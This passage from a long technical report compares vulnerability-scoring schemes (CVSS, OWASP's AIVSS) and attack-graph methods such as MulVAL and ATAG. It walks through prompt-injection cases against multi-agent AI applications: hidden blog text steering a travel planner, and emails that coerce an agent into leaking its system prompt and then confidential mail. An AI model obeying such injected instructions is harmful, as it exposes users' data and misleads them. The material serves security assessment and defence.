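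AIVSS can rank flaws differently from their base scores only if the flaws differ in their factors, threat or mitigation. This can be useful to a company with several agents. A flaw with a base score of 5.0 in an agent with a factor sum of 9 gets 9.4, while a flaw with a base score of 8.0 in an agent with a factor sum of 1 gets 8.2. But most of the rubric describes the agent, not the flaw. If a team scores its agent once and applies the total to every flaw in it, the factors won't help the team decide which to repair first.

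OWASP scores the factors separately for each flaw in its ten examples. The resulting scores reverse the CVSS order of only one of the 45 possible pairs, although OWASP warns that they can "significantly reshuffle the rank order". In that pair, errors that cascade from agent to agent go from 7.1 to 9.4, and a deepfake used for extortion goes from 7.4 to 9.3. OWASP recommends treating scores in the same band as equivalent, so even this reversal shouldn't affect priorities.

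The bands themselves change a great deal.

| Band | OWASP's ten examples by CVSS base score | The same ten by AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 |
| High | 3 | 3 |
| Critical | 3 | 7 |

A security team sorting by band, as OWASP advises, would have four groups before the adjustment and two after it. Some of that reduction may be justified, since OWASP chose these examples to illustrate serious risks. But a team with seven Critical flaws and no reason to prioritize one over another has lost information it had before the adjustment.

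Without credit for mitigation, the formula can never lower a score. OWASP accepts only version 4.0 base scores, because the metrics in version 3.1 aren't directly comparable, so the 4.3, 9.3 and 9.7 can't go into the formula. The version 4.0 counterpart of the supplier's worst-case vector also scores 10.0, which leaves no room for an uplift. Starting from that score, all three products score 10, including the chatbot that can only show text to the person who asked. Credit for strong mitigation would lower the chatbot's score to 6.7 at best. AIVSS can separate the products only if each maker first works out a CVSS base score for its own product, and those base scores would already reflect most of the difference between them.

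At the other end of the scale, a flaw with no impact, and so a base score of 0, can reach 9.7, or 10 if attackers are using it. The formula adds a share of the gap between the base score and 10, so a harmless flaw in a powerful agent gets a high score simply because the agent is powerful. OWASP describes agentic abilities as a "force multiplier", but multiplying a base score of 0 would leave it at 0.

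The formula also gives the factors the least influence on the most severe flaws. OWASP's example of tool misuse closely resembles the coding agent. An attacker injects instructions into an agent that can write and run code inside a company, and the agent infects internal systems. The base score is 9.4, the factor sum is 9.0 and the result is 9.9. If the company made a person approve every action, autonomy would fall from 1 to 0, but the score would drop by only 0.06 and still round to 9.9. For a flaw with a base score of 2.1, the same change would lower the score by 0.77 points. Yet human approval probably matters most for the agent that can infect a company's systems.

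OWASP writes that the unpredictability of agents calls for a shift from exploitability to probability, but the AIVSS formula has no input for a measured success rate. The closest input is the non-determinism factor. Read literally, this factor could be lower for a model that obeys hidden instructions every time than for one that obeys them a fifth of the time, because the first model is more predictable. The first model could therefore get a lower AIVSS score even though it is far easier to attack.

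### Facts that count twice

The factors are meant to measure what the agent adds to a technical flaw. But OWASP also tells analysts to judge the CVSS impact on other systems by everything the compromised agent can reach through its tools and other agents. In the tool misuse example, the impact on the agent's own system is High because the agent can run code, and the impact on other systems is High because the agent is connected to internal development tools. The analyst then gives the agent 1 for tools and 1 for multi-agent interaction, citing the same abilities and connections.

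In another example, an agent keeps an administrator's credentials from an earlier session. Because of those credentials, the impact values are High, which produces a base score of 8.7. The agent also gets 1 for persistence and 1 for identity because of them, and these two factors supply a quarter of the uplift that raises the score to 9.7.

This double counting means that OWASP's base scores already describe a particular deployment, so they aren't general ratings to which the factors add context. To avoid this, an organisation would have to score the flaw as if the agent had no tools, and prompt injection often has no impact to score without them.

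Threat information has little effect on an AIVSS score. FIRST's version 4.0 base scores already assume that attackers are using the flaw, and the AIVSS threat multiplier reduces only the uplift. If nobody had reported an exploit for the malicious library, its score would fall from 9.7 to 9.5.

OWASP's analysts don't always apply the definitions consistently either. Persistence is supposed to measure the agent's memory, but in the library example it gets 0.5 because the hidden code stays on the machine. In the deepfake example, most of the factors describe the attacker's own agent.

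In the example with the largest uplift, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goals by talking to it until it gives inaccurate results. The analyst set user interaction to Active because the attacker has to hold a conversation. FIRST counts only interaction by people other than the attacker, so the value should probably be None, which would raise the base score above the published 2.1.

### How OWASP defends the design

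OWASP acknowledges several of these limits. It states that AIVSS scores are ordinal and tells users not to average them or treat the difference between 9.4 and 9.7 as meaningful. This is good advice for using the scores, but the formula itself does arithmetic on ordinal scores and factor levels. Spring and colleagues' objection to CVSS applies with more force here, because AIVSS subtracts and multiplies CVSS scores that already come from arithmetic on ordinal values. The formula also weights all ten factors equally, so the ability to act under another account adds as much to the score as incomplete logs at the same level.

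The factors can also be used without arithmetic. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization* describes a tool that takes users through the ten factors, then sorts findings into bins instead of calculating with the factor scores. OWASP is also working on a decision-tree method, based on SSVC, to use alongside its scores.

The lowest mitigation value, 0.67, reflects OWASP's view that no safeguard can remove all the risk from a system whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. OWASP calls the value provisional. Its designers agreed on it among themselves and plan to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work. That is fair for a first draft, but for now no flaw with strong mitigation can score above 6.7, so none can be rated High or Critical. Partial mitigation caps the score at 8.3, which rules out Critical.

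A single judgment about safeguards can thus move a flaw across two bands. The malicious library scores 9.7 with weak mitigation, 8.1 with partial mitigation and 6.5 with strong mitigation. Assessors may disagree about which applies. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating in 60% of cases and differed by one level in nearly all the others. Many disagreements concerned controls that were documented but not visibly enforced, such as a vulnerability scan that may or may not block a release. In AIVSS, a disagreement of one level would change the library's severity band.

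The best defence of OWASP's scoring is its advice on large uplifts. When a flaw goes from 2.1 to 7.1, as in the example of the assistant's shifting goals, OWASP takes the gap as a sign that the deployment is the main source of risk and recommends restricting the agent instead of concentrating on the flaw. This advice suits prompt injection, which developers can't reliably fix. If the assistant's owner removed its long-term memory, stopped it from changing its own goals and required approval for its actions, the factor sum would fall from 6.5 to 4.0 and the score from 7.1 to 5.2.

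OWASP goes further, though, and says that patching without restricting the agent "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk". This is true of the score, since lowering the base score from 2.1 to 0 would only reduce the total from 7.1 to 6.3. But it is an odd claim about risk, because an attacker can't exploit a flaw that no longer exists. In practice a team would take a repaired flaw off its list. Still, most of the 7.1 evidently reflects the agent, so any other minor flaw in it would score about the same.

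### Evidence from a payment system

AIVSS appears to have had one validation study so far, and it used an older version. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's rules for letting AI shopping agents pay on a person's behalf. They identified 48 threats and scored them with AIVSS version 0.5. That version has a slightly different list of factors and averages the base score with their sum:

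AIVSS 0.5 = (Base + Factor sum) ÷ 2 × Threat × Mitigation

The researchers asked eight raters from universities and industry to assess 25 of the threats, to find out whether other people would reach the same ratings. Each rater completed two practice examples and then rated 15 of them, choosing values for the eleven CVSS base metrics and the ten factors. The researchers calculated the scores themselves so that arithmetic mistakes wouldn't count as disagreement. In 111 of the 120 ratings (92.5%), the severity band matched the original rater's.

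The result is encouraging after the scattered CVSS ratings that Wunder and colleagues collected, but it is easier for raters to agree on a band than on an exact score. Changing one factor by half a point moves a version 0.5 score by only about 0.24, so raters could disagree about several factors and still put a flaw in the same band. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. That range is compatible with anything from moderate to nearly perfect agreement.

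The raters may also have agreed more because Aviv and colleagues tightened the rubric. They counted non-determinism only when a language model's decision helped the attack succeed, and self-modification only when the agent could change its own code, instructions, settings or policy while running. OWASP gave the malicious library the maximum score for non-determinism because its hidden code might activate unpredictably, but it would probably have scored 0 under the tighter rule.

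Agreement between raters doesn't show that the scores correspond to harm. The researchers built a test system and carried out attacks covering all eight threats rated High, which shows that those threats are real. They didn't measure whether these attacks did more damage than lower-scored threats would. No company was running the complete protocol in public at the time, so there were no records of losses to compare with the ratings.

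Their two threats also show how much a score depends on the version of the formula. In one, an attacker plants misleading text in a shop's catalogue before the agent draws up the purchase for the user to approve. In the other, an attacker reuses an authorisation that the user gave for an earlier payment. The researchers scored this second threat once for a single shopping agent and once for a group of agents. The last column shows the scores that the version 0.8 formula gives for the same inputs.

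| Threat | Base score | Factor sum | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading catalogue text | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 9.4 |
| Reused authorisation, one agent | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| Reused authorisation, several agents | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 9.4 |

A flaw with a base score of 8.9 counts as Medium under the older version and Critical under version 0.8, even when the facts are the same. The older formula could lower a score, and it gave more weight to the deployment: the difference between one agent and several changed the score by 0.4 points instead of 0.1. The study's evidence of agreement doesn't automatically apply to version 0.8, because the newer formula places the boundaries between bands differently relative to the raters' answers.

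### Separate scores and observed behaviour

The agent can be scored separately from the flaw. *SkillVetBench* (2026) assesses skills, which are add-ons that extend what an agent can do. It reports a CVSS version 4.0 score and a separate agentic score for each skill. CVSS has no metric for how easily text can hijack a model or for how one skill can amplify another, so a skill that looks harmless as code may still get a high agentic score, and the gap between the two scores is itself a warning.

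Reporting the CVSS score and the factor sum separately seems better than combining them, for much the same reason that OWASP gives for paying attention to large uplifts. Someone who sees a CVSS score of 2.1 next to a factor sum of 6.5 knows to restrict the agent, whereas a combined score of 7.1 alone doesn't show whether the severity comes from the flaw or the agent. OWASP makes recording the inputs optional, and requiring it would fix much of the problem without changing the formula.

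Another way to fill the gaps in CVSS is to attack the finished product and grade what it does. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a scale that rates an agent's actions by severity, from harmless behaviour up to actions that escalate an attack. The email assistant's maker could send it the same hidden instruction a hundred times and count how often it ignored the instruction, only searched for the bank's email, or forwarded that email to the stranger. The maker would then be measuring both the success rate and the harm instead of guessing them.

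Grading hundreds of runs by hand is slow, so the researchers tested three language models as judges. Each judge matched the reference grade exactly in more than 85% of cases. When they were wrong, they more often rated an action too severely than too leniently, sometimes mistaking a harmless outgoing message for part of an attack. But in the most serious cases, where the agent sent something out and a later step made the attack worse, all three judges graded every chain by its worst single action and missed the escalation.

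## How attack graphs rank vulnerabilities

CVSS, SSVC and AIVSS usually rate flaws one at a time, so they too can miss an escalation. An attack graph starts from the whole chain of steps. Researchers developed attack graphs for computer networks, where breaking into one machine often lets an attacker reach the next.

### Three flaws on a small network

A company has three machines, each with one known flaw. A test machine has no network connection, and its flaw has a base score of 9.8 and gives an attacker complete control. The gateway is the only machine reachable from the internet. Its flaw scores 6.5 because it does limited harm to the gateway itself, but an attacker who exploits it can send traffic to the machines behind it. A database sits behind the gateway, and its flaw scores 7.5 because it exposes every record.

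Suppose an attacker on the internet wants the records. His attack on the gateway works with probability 0.6, and his attack on the database works with probability 0.5. He needs both to work, so this attack path (a chain of steps from his starting point to his goal) succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

| Machine | Base score | Who can reach it | Chance of losing the records after fixing this flaw |
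|---|---|---|---|
| Test machine | 9.8 | Only someone in the room | 0.3 |
| Database | 7.5 | Only the gateway | 0 |
| Gateway | 6.5 | Anyone on the internet | 0 |

A team that repaired the flaws in order of base score would start with the test machine, which would leave the records as exposed as before.

Environmental scores would correct some of this. If the company recorded that an attacker must come to the test machine in person, and that the company needs little from that machine, the 9.8 would fall to 5.0, as it did for the museum's screen. The database flaw would fall from 7.5 to 6.5 because an attacker has to be on the neighbouring network. But the new scores wouldn't show that repairing the gateway stops attackers from reaching the database flaw.

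The gateway and the database rank equally in the graph, since fixing either one cuts the path. The company might choose to fix the gateway because it also protects other machines, or because repairing the database would interrupt the business.

### State graphs and logical graphs

A step's preconditions are the conditions it needs, and its postconditions are the conditions it creates. The preconditions of an attack on the database are that the flaw exists and that the attacker can send traffic to the machine. The postcondition is that the attacker has the records. Software can build a graph by matching the postconditions of one step to the preconditions of another.

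In a state graph, each node describes the whole network at one moment, including everything the attacker controls, and each edge is an action that changes one state into another. These graphs grow very quickly. With 20 machines, each either controlled by the attacker or not, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. If the attacker can break into a printer and a mail server in either order, the graph needs a separate route for each order.

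A logical attack graph has nodes for individual facts instead of whole states. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) describes three kinds of node: facts about the network, privileges the attacker can gain, and actions that lead from one to the other. An action needs all its preconditions, while a privilege needs only one action that grants it. For the 20 machines, the graph needs one node for control of each machine, plus nodes for the facts and actions behind them.

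The graph can record each attack just once because it assumes monotonicity, meaning that an attacker never loses a capability once he has gained it. Under this assumption, it makes no difference whether he attacks the printer or the mail server first. The order would matter if breaking into the mail server could lock him out of the printer.

Researchers have proposed several other types of graph, and the main difference between them is what a node represents.

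| Type | What a node represents |
|---|---|
| Attack tree | A goal of the attacker, broken down into simpler goals and finally into basic actions |
| State graph | The state of the whole network |
| Exploit dependency graph | An exploit or a security condition, each appearing once |
| Logical attack graph | A fact, an action or a privilege |
| Bayesian attack graph | A condition, step or privilege with a probability attached |

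Attack trees are the oldest form of attack graph. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, trace them to a 1991 proposal that closely resembled the fault trees engineers use to study how equipment fails. They found more than 30 methods that use attack trees or related graphs to model attacks and defences.

### How MulVAL derives an attack

Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, presented a tool that works out an attacker's possible steps automatically, and later work turned its reasoning into logical attack graphs. MulVAL uses Datalog, a language for stating facts and rules. A typical fact looks like this:

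`vulExists(webServer, 'CVE-2002-0392', httpd)`

One fact, for example, is that the program httpd on the machine webServer has the flaw CVE-2002-0392. A scanner on each machine supplies facts like this, along with the machine's settings. A vulnerability database describes what each flaw allows, and firewall settings show which machines can contact which others. Administrators specify who has an account on each machine and who may read or change which data.

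A rule states that if certain things are true, something else is true as well. In words, one of MulVAL's main rules says that an attacker can run code on a machine, with the rights of a particular program, if:

1. the program has a flaw that lets a remote attacker gain privileges;
2. the program runs with those rights and listens for network traffic on a particular port; and
3. the attacker can send traffic to that port.

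Under another rule, someone who can run code on one machine can send traffic wherever the network allows that machine to send it. The first rule's conclusion is therefore a precondition of the second, whose conclusion can satisfy the third condition of the first. MulVAL applies its rules repeatedly until nothing new follows, then compares what the attacker can access with what the administrators permit.

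Ou and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated attack on a network that had a web server, a file server and staff workstations:

1. The web server has a flaw and accepts traffic from the internet, so the attacker can run code on it.
2. The web server can contact the file server, which also has a flaw, so the attacker takes control of the file server and can change any file there.
3. The workstations run programs stored on the file server. When an employee opens a program that the attacker has altered, he gains control of the workstation and the project plans on it.

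The last step exploits the ordinary practice of running programs from a central server, not a software flaw. MulVAL found it only because its designers had written rules for file sharing. Ou and colleagues stopped the attack without repairing a flaw, by moving the web pages onto the web server and blocking traffic from the outer part of the network to the inner part. MulVAL then confirmed that the attacker could no longer break the access policy.

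MulVAL also analyzed part of a real network with seven hundred users. The workstations had four known flaws, but only one led to a policy violation: a bug in libpng, a library for reading picture files, that an outsider could exploit. The other three were in the operating system's kernel, and an attacker could use them only if he already had access to the machine. The administrators repaired the library but could leave the kernel alone and avoid a reboot, because they trusted everyone with an account. Leaving the kernel flaws in place would be unsafe if that trust were misplaced or an attacker stole an employee's password.

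The method is fast enough for large networks. In 2005, on a desktop computer, MulVAL analysed 1,000 simulated machines in under four seconds and 2,000 in about 16. Its 24 rules described general methods of attack, so nobody had to write a new rule for each new flaw.

MulVAL's rules covered flaws that give an attacker new privileges or stop a service, which made up 84% of the flaws it could detect in Red Hat Linux. It had no rules for flaws that only leak or alter data, because the vulnerability database didn't specify which data. MulVAL therefore could not have represented the database flaw in the three-machine example.

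### Ranking with a random walk

A complete graph of a real network is too large for a person to read. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, counted 495,360 attack paths through the networks of eight fictitious organisations with 199 machines in total. A team needs a way to rank the graph's contents before deciding what to repair.

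*Ranking Attack Graphs* (Mehta, Bartzis and colleagues, 2006) adapts PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. PageRank is based on a hypothetical person who clicks on links at random and occasionally starts again elsewhere. A page's rank is the share of time this person spends on it. The paper ranks the states of an attack graph in a similar way, so a state ranks highly if an attacker is likely to reach it.

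Suppose an attacker in the three-machine network takes the next available step with probability 0.85 and otherwise starts again from the internet. He also starts again once he has the records. Each state after the first then has 0.85 times the rank of the state before it, and the ranks add up to 1.

| State | Rank |
|---|---|
| Outside the network | 0.389 |
| In control of the gateway | 0.85 × 0.389 = 0.330 |
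| In possession of the records | 0.85 × 0.330 = 0.281 |
| In control of the test machine | 0 |

The ranking correctly puts the test machine last, but it puts the records below the gateway even though the attacker wants the records. A random walk measures how easily someone could reach a state by chance, while real attackers choose steps that bring them closer to something valuable.

Two years later, Sawilla and Ou's *Identifying Critical Attack Assets in Dependency Attack Graphs* proposed AssetRank, a generalisation of PageRank that works backwards from the attacker's goals. Each goal starts with some importance, which flows to whatever the attacker needs to reach it. If he has several alternatives, they split the importance, since he can do without any one of them. If he needs several things together, each receives the full amount. PageRank has no equivalent of this second case, because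 a web surfer never has to follow two links at once.

In the three-machine network, importance flows from the records to the database flaw and to control of the gateway, and from there to the gateway flaw. If a payroll server were also behind the gateway, the gateway flaw would receive importance from both machines and could rank above the database flaw. The test machine would still receive none. A sensible administrator would repair the gateway first for the same reasons.

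The company can use AssetRank values to put flaws in order, but the values are not probabilities. They don't measure how likely the company is to lose the records or how much a repair would reduce that chance.

### Probabilities and Bayesian attack graphs

A Bayesian attack graph attaches a probability to each uncertain element and calculates how likely the attacker is to reach each node. Matthews, Soudjani and van Moorsel (2021), in *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, define three types of node. Leaf nodes are starting facts, such as the existence of a flaw. An AND node is possible only if all the nodes leading to it are true, and an OR node needs at least one of them. If two inputs are independent and have probabilities a and b, then:

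AND: a × b

OR: 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Suppose an employee's laptop can also connect to the company's internal network from home, and the attacker has a 0.4 chance of taking it over. He can now get inside through either the gateway or the laptop, and his chance of doing so is 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76. He still has to exploit the database flaw, so his chance of getting the records is 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38.

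Treating the two paths as independent gives too high a probability. The gateway path has a probability of 0.3 and the laptop path 0.2, which the OR formula combines into 0.44. But both paths depend on the same database flaw. In this model, if the attack on the database fails for someone who came through the gateway, it also fails for someone who came through the laptop. A Bayesian graph avoids the mistake by giving the database flaw a single node that both paths share.

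The extra connection also changes the ranking.

| Flaw fixed | Chance of losing the records |
|---|---|
| None | 0.38 |
| Test machine | 0.38 |
| Laptop | 0.30 |
| Gateway | 0.20 |
| Database | 0 |

The gateway and the database are no longer tied, because an attacker can get around a repaired gateway.

Analysts can also update these graphs with evidence during an attack. If an alarm shows that the attacker controls the gateway, his chance of getting the records rises from 0.38 to 0.5. If the records turn up for sale, the chance that the gateway was compromised rises from 0.6 to 0.79 (0.3 ÷ 0.38), so investigators should probably look there first.

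Exact calculation is slow for large graphs, so Matthews and colleagues use simulation to estimate the probability that the attacker reaches each node. In the simplest version, a computer draws a random yes or no for every leaf, works out which nodes the attacker reaches, and repeats this many times. The estimate for each node is the share of runs in which the attacker reaches it. Graphs with loops, such as those where two machines can each be reached from the other, need special treatment first because a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops.

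The weakest part of the method is its source of probabilities. Matthews and colleagues note that researchers often estimate them from a flaw's CVSS vector. For example, one could divide the version 3.1 exploitability score by its maximum, 3.887. A flaw that an attacker can exploit over a network without obstacles, privileges or a user's help would then have a probability of 1. If the attacker had to be on an adjacent network, the probability would be 0.73.

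Probabilities derived from CVSS scores look more precise than they are. CVSS ignores success rates, so rescaling its scores cannot recover them. Every flaw rated easiest to exploit would also get the same probability, whether attackers exploit it daily or never. The attack vector may count twice, because the graph already records which machines the attacker can reach. A probability based on observed attempts would be much better, but few organisations have such data for each flaw.

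Sensitivity analysis helps somewhat by measuring how much the final answer changes when one estimate changes. In the network with the laptop, lowering the attacker's chance at the database by 0.1 lowers his overall chance by 0.076, compared with 0.03 for the gateway and 0.02 for the laptop. The company should therefore estimate the database figure most carefully. If the ranking stays the same across all plausible estimates, the exact values hardly matter.

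### Cutting every path

A company can also avoid probabilities altogether and look for the smallest or cheapest set of changes that leaves the attacker without a path. Tayouri and colleagues describe a method of this kind that Lingyu Wang, Steven Noel and Sushil Jajodia published in 2006, known as minimum network hardening. An analyst can write the attacker's goal as a logical statement about the flaws:

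Records lost = (gateway flaw OR laptop flaw) AND database flaw

The attacker fails if this statement is false, which happens if the company repairs the database flaw or repairs both the gateway and laptop flaws. Any other set of repairs that stops the attacker includes one of these two sets.

The company can then compare the downtime each option requires. If repairing the database takes eight hours and repairing the laptop and the gateway takes an hour each, it should repair the laptop and the gateway, even though the database flaw ranks highest individually. A list that ranks flaws individually can't show this, because repairing only the laptop or only the gateway leaves a path open. In a large graph, there may be far too many combinations to check one by one, so finding the set of repairs with the least downtime can take a very long time.

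This approach suits a company that has the budget to close every path. Other companies need to know which repairs help most. *VulRG* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) ranks repairs by how much each would reduce a risk score for the whole system. It uses one graph to find the shortest routes to important machines and another to trace how damage to one component affects those that depend on it. The ranking helps a company with a limited budget choose what to repair first, but the score combines CVSS, EPSS and other data, so it has the same weaknesses as they do.

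### What the methods assume

The three-machine example depends on five assumptions, which most attack-graph methods share to some degree. The last two apply only when the graph uses probabilities.

| Assumption | In the three-machine network | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst knows the flaws | Each machine has one flaw | Nobody has yet discovered a second flaw in the gateway |
| The analyst knows the connections | Nobody can reach the test machine over a network | An engineer plugs it into the network for an afternoon |
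| Monotonicity | The attacker keeps control of the gateway while he attacks the database | Staff notice him and shut him out |
| Success probabilities are fixed | The chances stay at 0.6 and 0.5 | Someone publishes a better attack tool |
| Steps are independent, or the graph models their dependence | Success at the gateway says nothing about the database | The same team neglects updates on both |

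Ou and colleagues partly addressed the problem of unknown flaws with MulVAL, which can model a hypothetical flaw in a program and check whether the access policy would still hold. For 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of software, checking every possible single flaw took 12 seconds, and checking every pair took 273 seconds. The analysis shows an administrator where the discovery of one new flaw would expose something important, though it doesn't predict which flaws exist.

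Monotonicity is a mostly cautious assumption because it overstates what the attacker can do. This does little harm when an administrator only wants to know which attacks are possible, but it can distort a ranking because a path that would probably get the attacker caught counts as much as one that is unlikely to be detected.

Errors in the probabilities can make an attack path seem more or less likely than it is. If the attacker has three independent attempts at the database, his chance of success there rises from 0.5 to 0.875, which raises the probability of the original gateway path from 0.3 to 0.525. If the company neglects updates, and an attacker who gets through the gateway therefore has an 80% chance of success at the database, the path has a probability of 0.48. Kordy and colleagues point out that an attack's cost or duration is simpler to calculate than its probability, which requires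 extra assumptions such as independence between all the basic actions. All five assumptions are easier to defend for conventional servers than for language models.

### How many attacks the rules cover

An attack graph can contain only steps that somebody has written rules for. Tayouri and colleagues collected MulVAL's rules from the research literature and compared them with ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the non-profit MITRE. Of 938 publications that mentioned MulVAL, 38 extended it. The combined rules could express 42 of the 205 techniques, or about 20%. The researchers concluded that MulVAL couldn't yet be considered a reliable tool for assessing risk.

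Coverage varied a lot between the stages of an attack.

| Stage | Techniques in ATT&CK | Techniques the rules could express |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into a network | 9 | 5 |
| Stealing passwords and other credentials | 14 | 7 |
| Moving to other machines | 9 | 3 |
| Avoiding detection | 37 | 3 |
| Communicating with compromised machines | 16 | 0 |
| Gathering information before an attack | 10 | 0 |

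The 20% figure probably overstates the gap for ranking flaws. MulVAL models an attacker who already knows the network, so it needs fewer rules about gathering information. The rules also tend to cover popular techniques. ATT&CK lists which known attacker groups use each technique, and the covered techniques account for 34% of these group-technique pairings.

The figure overstates coverage in other respects. Tayouri and colleagues counted a technique as covered if the rules could express one way of carrying it out, although attackers may have many. The rules also come from separate papers that use terms differently, so nobody can simply load them all into one program. For example, "user" means an account on a machine in one paper and a person in another. Some extensions, including one for machine-learning systems, cover attacks outside the ATT&CK comparison.

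### Tests against human attackers

Sommestad and Sandström tested MulVAL's predictions against attacks by real people. They built the eight fictitious organisations from virtual machines and used scripts to imitate employees who opened every attachment and clicked every link. The commercial scanner Nexpose supplied the list of flaws. Two teams of Swedish security specialists then attacked for 48 hours in November 2012, using only publicly available tools. They took complete control of 40 of the 199 machines.

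| MulVAL's prediction | Teams took control | Teams did not |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can take complete control | 6 | 74 |
| An attacker can't take complete control | 34 | 85 |

The teams took control of 8% of the machines that MulVAL had marked as possible targets and 29% of those it had marked as impossible. An administrator who relied on these predictions would have protected the wrong machines.

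Most of the errors came from the information MulVAL received and how it interpreted that information. The scanner had missed the flaws that the teams used on all 34 of the machines that were supposedly impossible to compromise. One missed Windows flaw accounted for 24 of the compromised machines, so another scanner or set of machines might have produced quite different results. But even after the researchers added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL correctly predicted complete control for only seven of the 34. It assumed that a remote attack gives an attacker only an ordinary user's rights, which was wrong for these flaws.

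After the researchers corrected this as well, MulVAL predicted all 40 successes, but it also marked the vast majority of the other machines as possible targets. Predicting that nearly every machine could be compromised misses few attacks, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to repair. The networks were unusually neglected, with some machines that nobody had updated for a decade, so MulVAL might give more useful results on a well-maintained network.

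The 34 wrongly cleared machines are clear evidence against MulVAL, but the 74 that survived aren't, because the teams may have run out of time or not tried the right attack. Sommestad and Sandström answer the possible objection that the test was really of the scanner by saying that researchers promote attack graphs partly because they can work automatically from a scanner's results. That seems right for an organisation deciding whether to buy such a tool, but the test is less discouraging for someone who can check the inputs by hand.

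The test compared the machines an attacker could reach with the machines the teams took over. It didn't test the rankings that AssetRank, a Bayesian graph or a minimum set of repairs would have produced. Each of these methods starts from the same graph, so poor inputs would harm their rankings too, but accurate inputs wouldn't guarantee a good ranking.

The evidence for the rankings themselves is weaker. Sawilla and Ou judged AssetRank by whether its results matched intuition about which flaws mattered in their example networks. *A Survey on Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 82 studies, 27 of which used graphs. Of those 27, 12 used controlled experiments, often with synthetic data; 11 used case studies and seven used simulations. The survey also found that studies often omitted details such as the network's layout, which makes the studies hard to repeat.

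One study in the survey did use real attacks, comparing several CVSS-based scores for whole systems with the time attackers took to compromise those systems. This can show whether a system with a worse score is compromised sooner, but not whether a team repaired its flaws in the best order. A direct test would need two copies of the same network. Defenders would repair the ten flaws with the highest CVSS scores in one copy and the ten that an attack graph ranks highest in the other. Several teams of attackers would then try to reach the same records in both.

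## Attack graphs built for AI applications

MulVAL's rules describe programs, ports and user accounts, so they can't represent an attack in which a stranger's text passes from one language model to another. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL to applications made of several agents by adding facts and rules while keeping its way of deriving attacks.

### Agents as facts in MulVAL

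An analyst describes the application to ATAG with facts of these kinds.

| Fact | What it records |
|---|---|
| Input and output agents | Which agents take the user's request and produce the final text or action |
| Links | Which agents pass data to each other, directly or through memory |
| Tools | Which tools each agent can run |
| External interaction | Which agents exchange data with websites or mail servers |
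| Model | Which language model each agent runs on |
| Vulnerabilities | Which attacks that model falls for |
| Missing guardrails | Which safeguards an agent lacks, such as a filter on its input |

No public catalogue lists vulnerabilities by model version, so Gandhi and colleagues started one. It has 44 records on 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the team's own attacks. Each record lists the attack, the model version, the tools involved, the kind of harm, a severity and, where known, the attack success rate. One record covers a malicious file planted among the documents an application retrieves. The attack worked 64% of the time against a small version of Meta's Llama 3, and the record gives it a severity of 4.0.

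The database has little more than one record per model version, which is too few to show that a model resists an attack. Most of its success rates also come from other researchers' test set-ups, which may differ considerably from the application under analysis.

Gandhi and colleagues tried ATAG on two applications they had attacked. One uses three agents, working in sequence, to plan trips for travellers, such as a five-day cultural trip to Palermo.

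1. The attacker adds a sentence to the request, telling the application to prefer a certain travel blog. The agent that picks out the destination and dates has no input filter, so it passes the sentence on.
2. The research agent opens the blog, which belongs to the attacker. Text hidden from human readers recommends a bar at coordinates he has chosen, and the agent adds the bar to its notes.
3. The last agent writes the bar into the itinerary, which sends the traveller to a place that may be dangerous.

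MulVAL derives this path with three rules. An agent is vulnerable to prompt injection if it takes the user's request, has no input filter and runs on a model that accepts malicious links. The next agent can be misused if it receives data from such an agent, can reach the internet and runs on a model that follows those links. An output agent that receives data from the misused agent will produce misinformation if its model accepts planted content.

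The graph shows that a filter on the first agent would break the chain. However, MulVAL treats a filter as either present or missing, so adding one removes the path even if the filter catches only half of malicious requests. Gandhi and colleagues also don't explain how the attacker gets a sentence into somebody else's request.

### Stealing email through a chain of agents

The other application answers email. An orchestrator agent assigns work to a fetcher that collects messages, a categoriser and a prioritiser that sort them, and a drafter that writes and sends the replies.

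The attacker first sent an email that threatened the categoriser with termination and told it to include its system prompt in its output. The drafter sent the system prompt back in a reply, which showed the attacker how the application worked. The attacker then sent an email marked urgent that asked for recent messages with words such as "Confidential" in the subject. The drafter had permission to search the mailbox and send replies, and it replied with the subjects, senders and opening words of the messages it found.

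ATAG produced a graph that ended in this data theft, and Gandhi and colleagues concluded that it had captured every attack they demonstrated. But they had written the rules for these attacks. For example, their rule for data theft requires the drafter to have already leaked instructions, because their attack worked that way. An attacker who guessed how the application worked could skip that step, but the rules don't include that path. A proper test would apply the same rules to an application and attacks that another team had designed.

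The rules also start the path with an injection into the orchestrator, which takes the user's request, even though the attacker's text arrives by email through the fetcher. If the owner added a filter that checked only users' requests, MulVAL would find no path to the data, but malicious emails would still arrive.

Small omissions have large effects in such a graph. The facts printed for this application list the drafter's lack of a filter twice and omit both the categoriser's model and its lack of a filter. This is probably a mistake, since the categoriser appears in the published graph. But anyone who ran MulVAL on the printed facts would find no route to the data and might conclude that the mailbox was safe.

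ATAG has a fact for tools, but none of the published rules uses it and neither case study includes it. The rules cover only whether an agent is in contact with a mail server, so they treat an agent that can only read mail the same as one that can also delete it.

### ATAG's two risk scores

ATAG can score each agent and each path. The score for an agent is:

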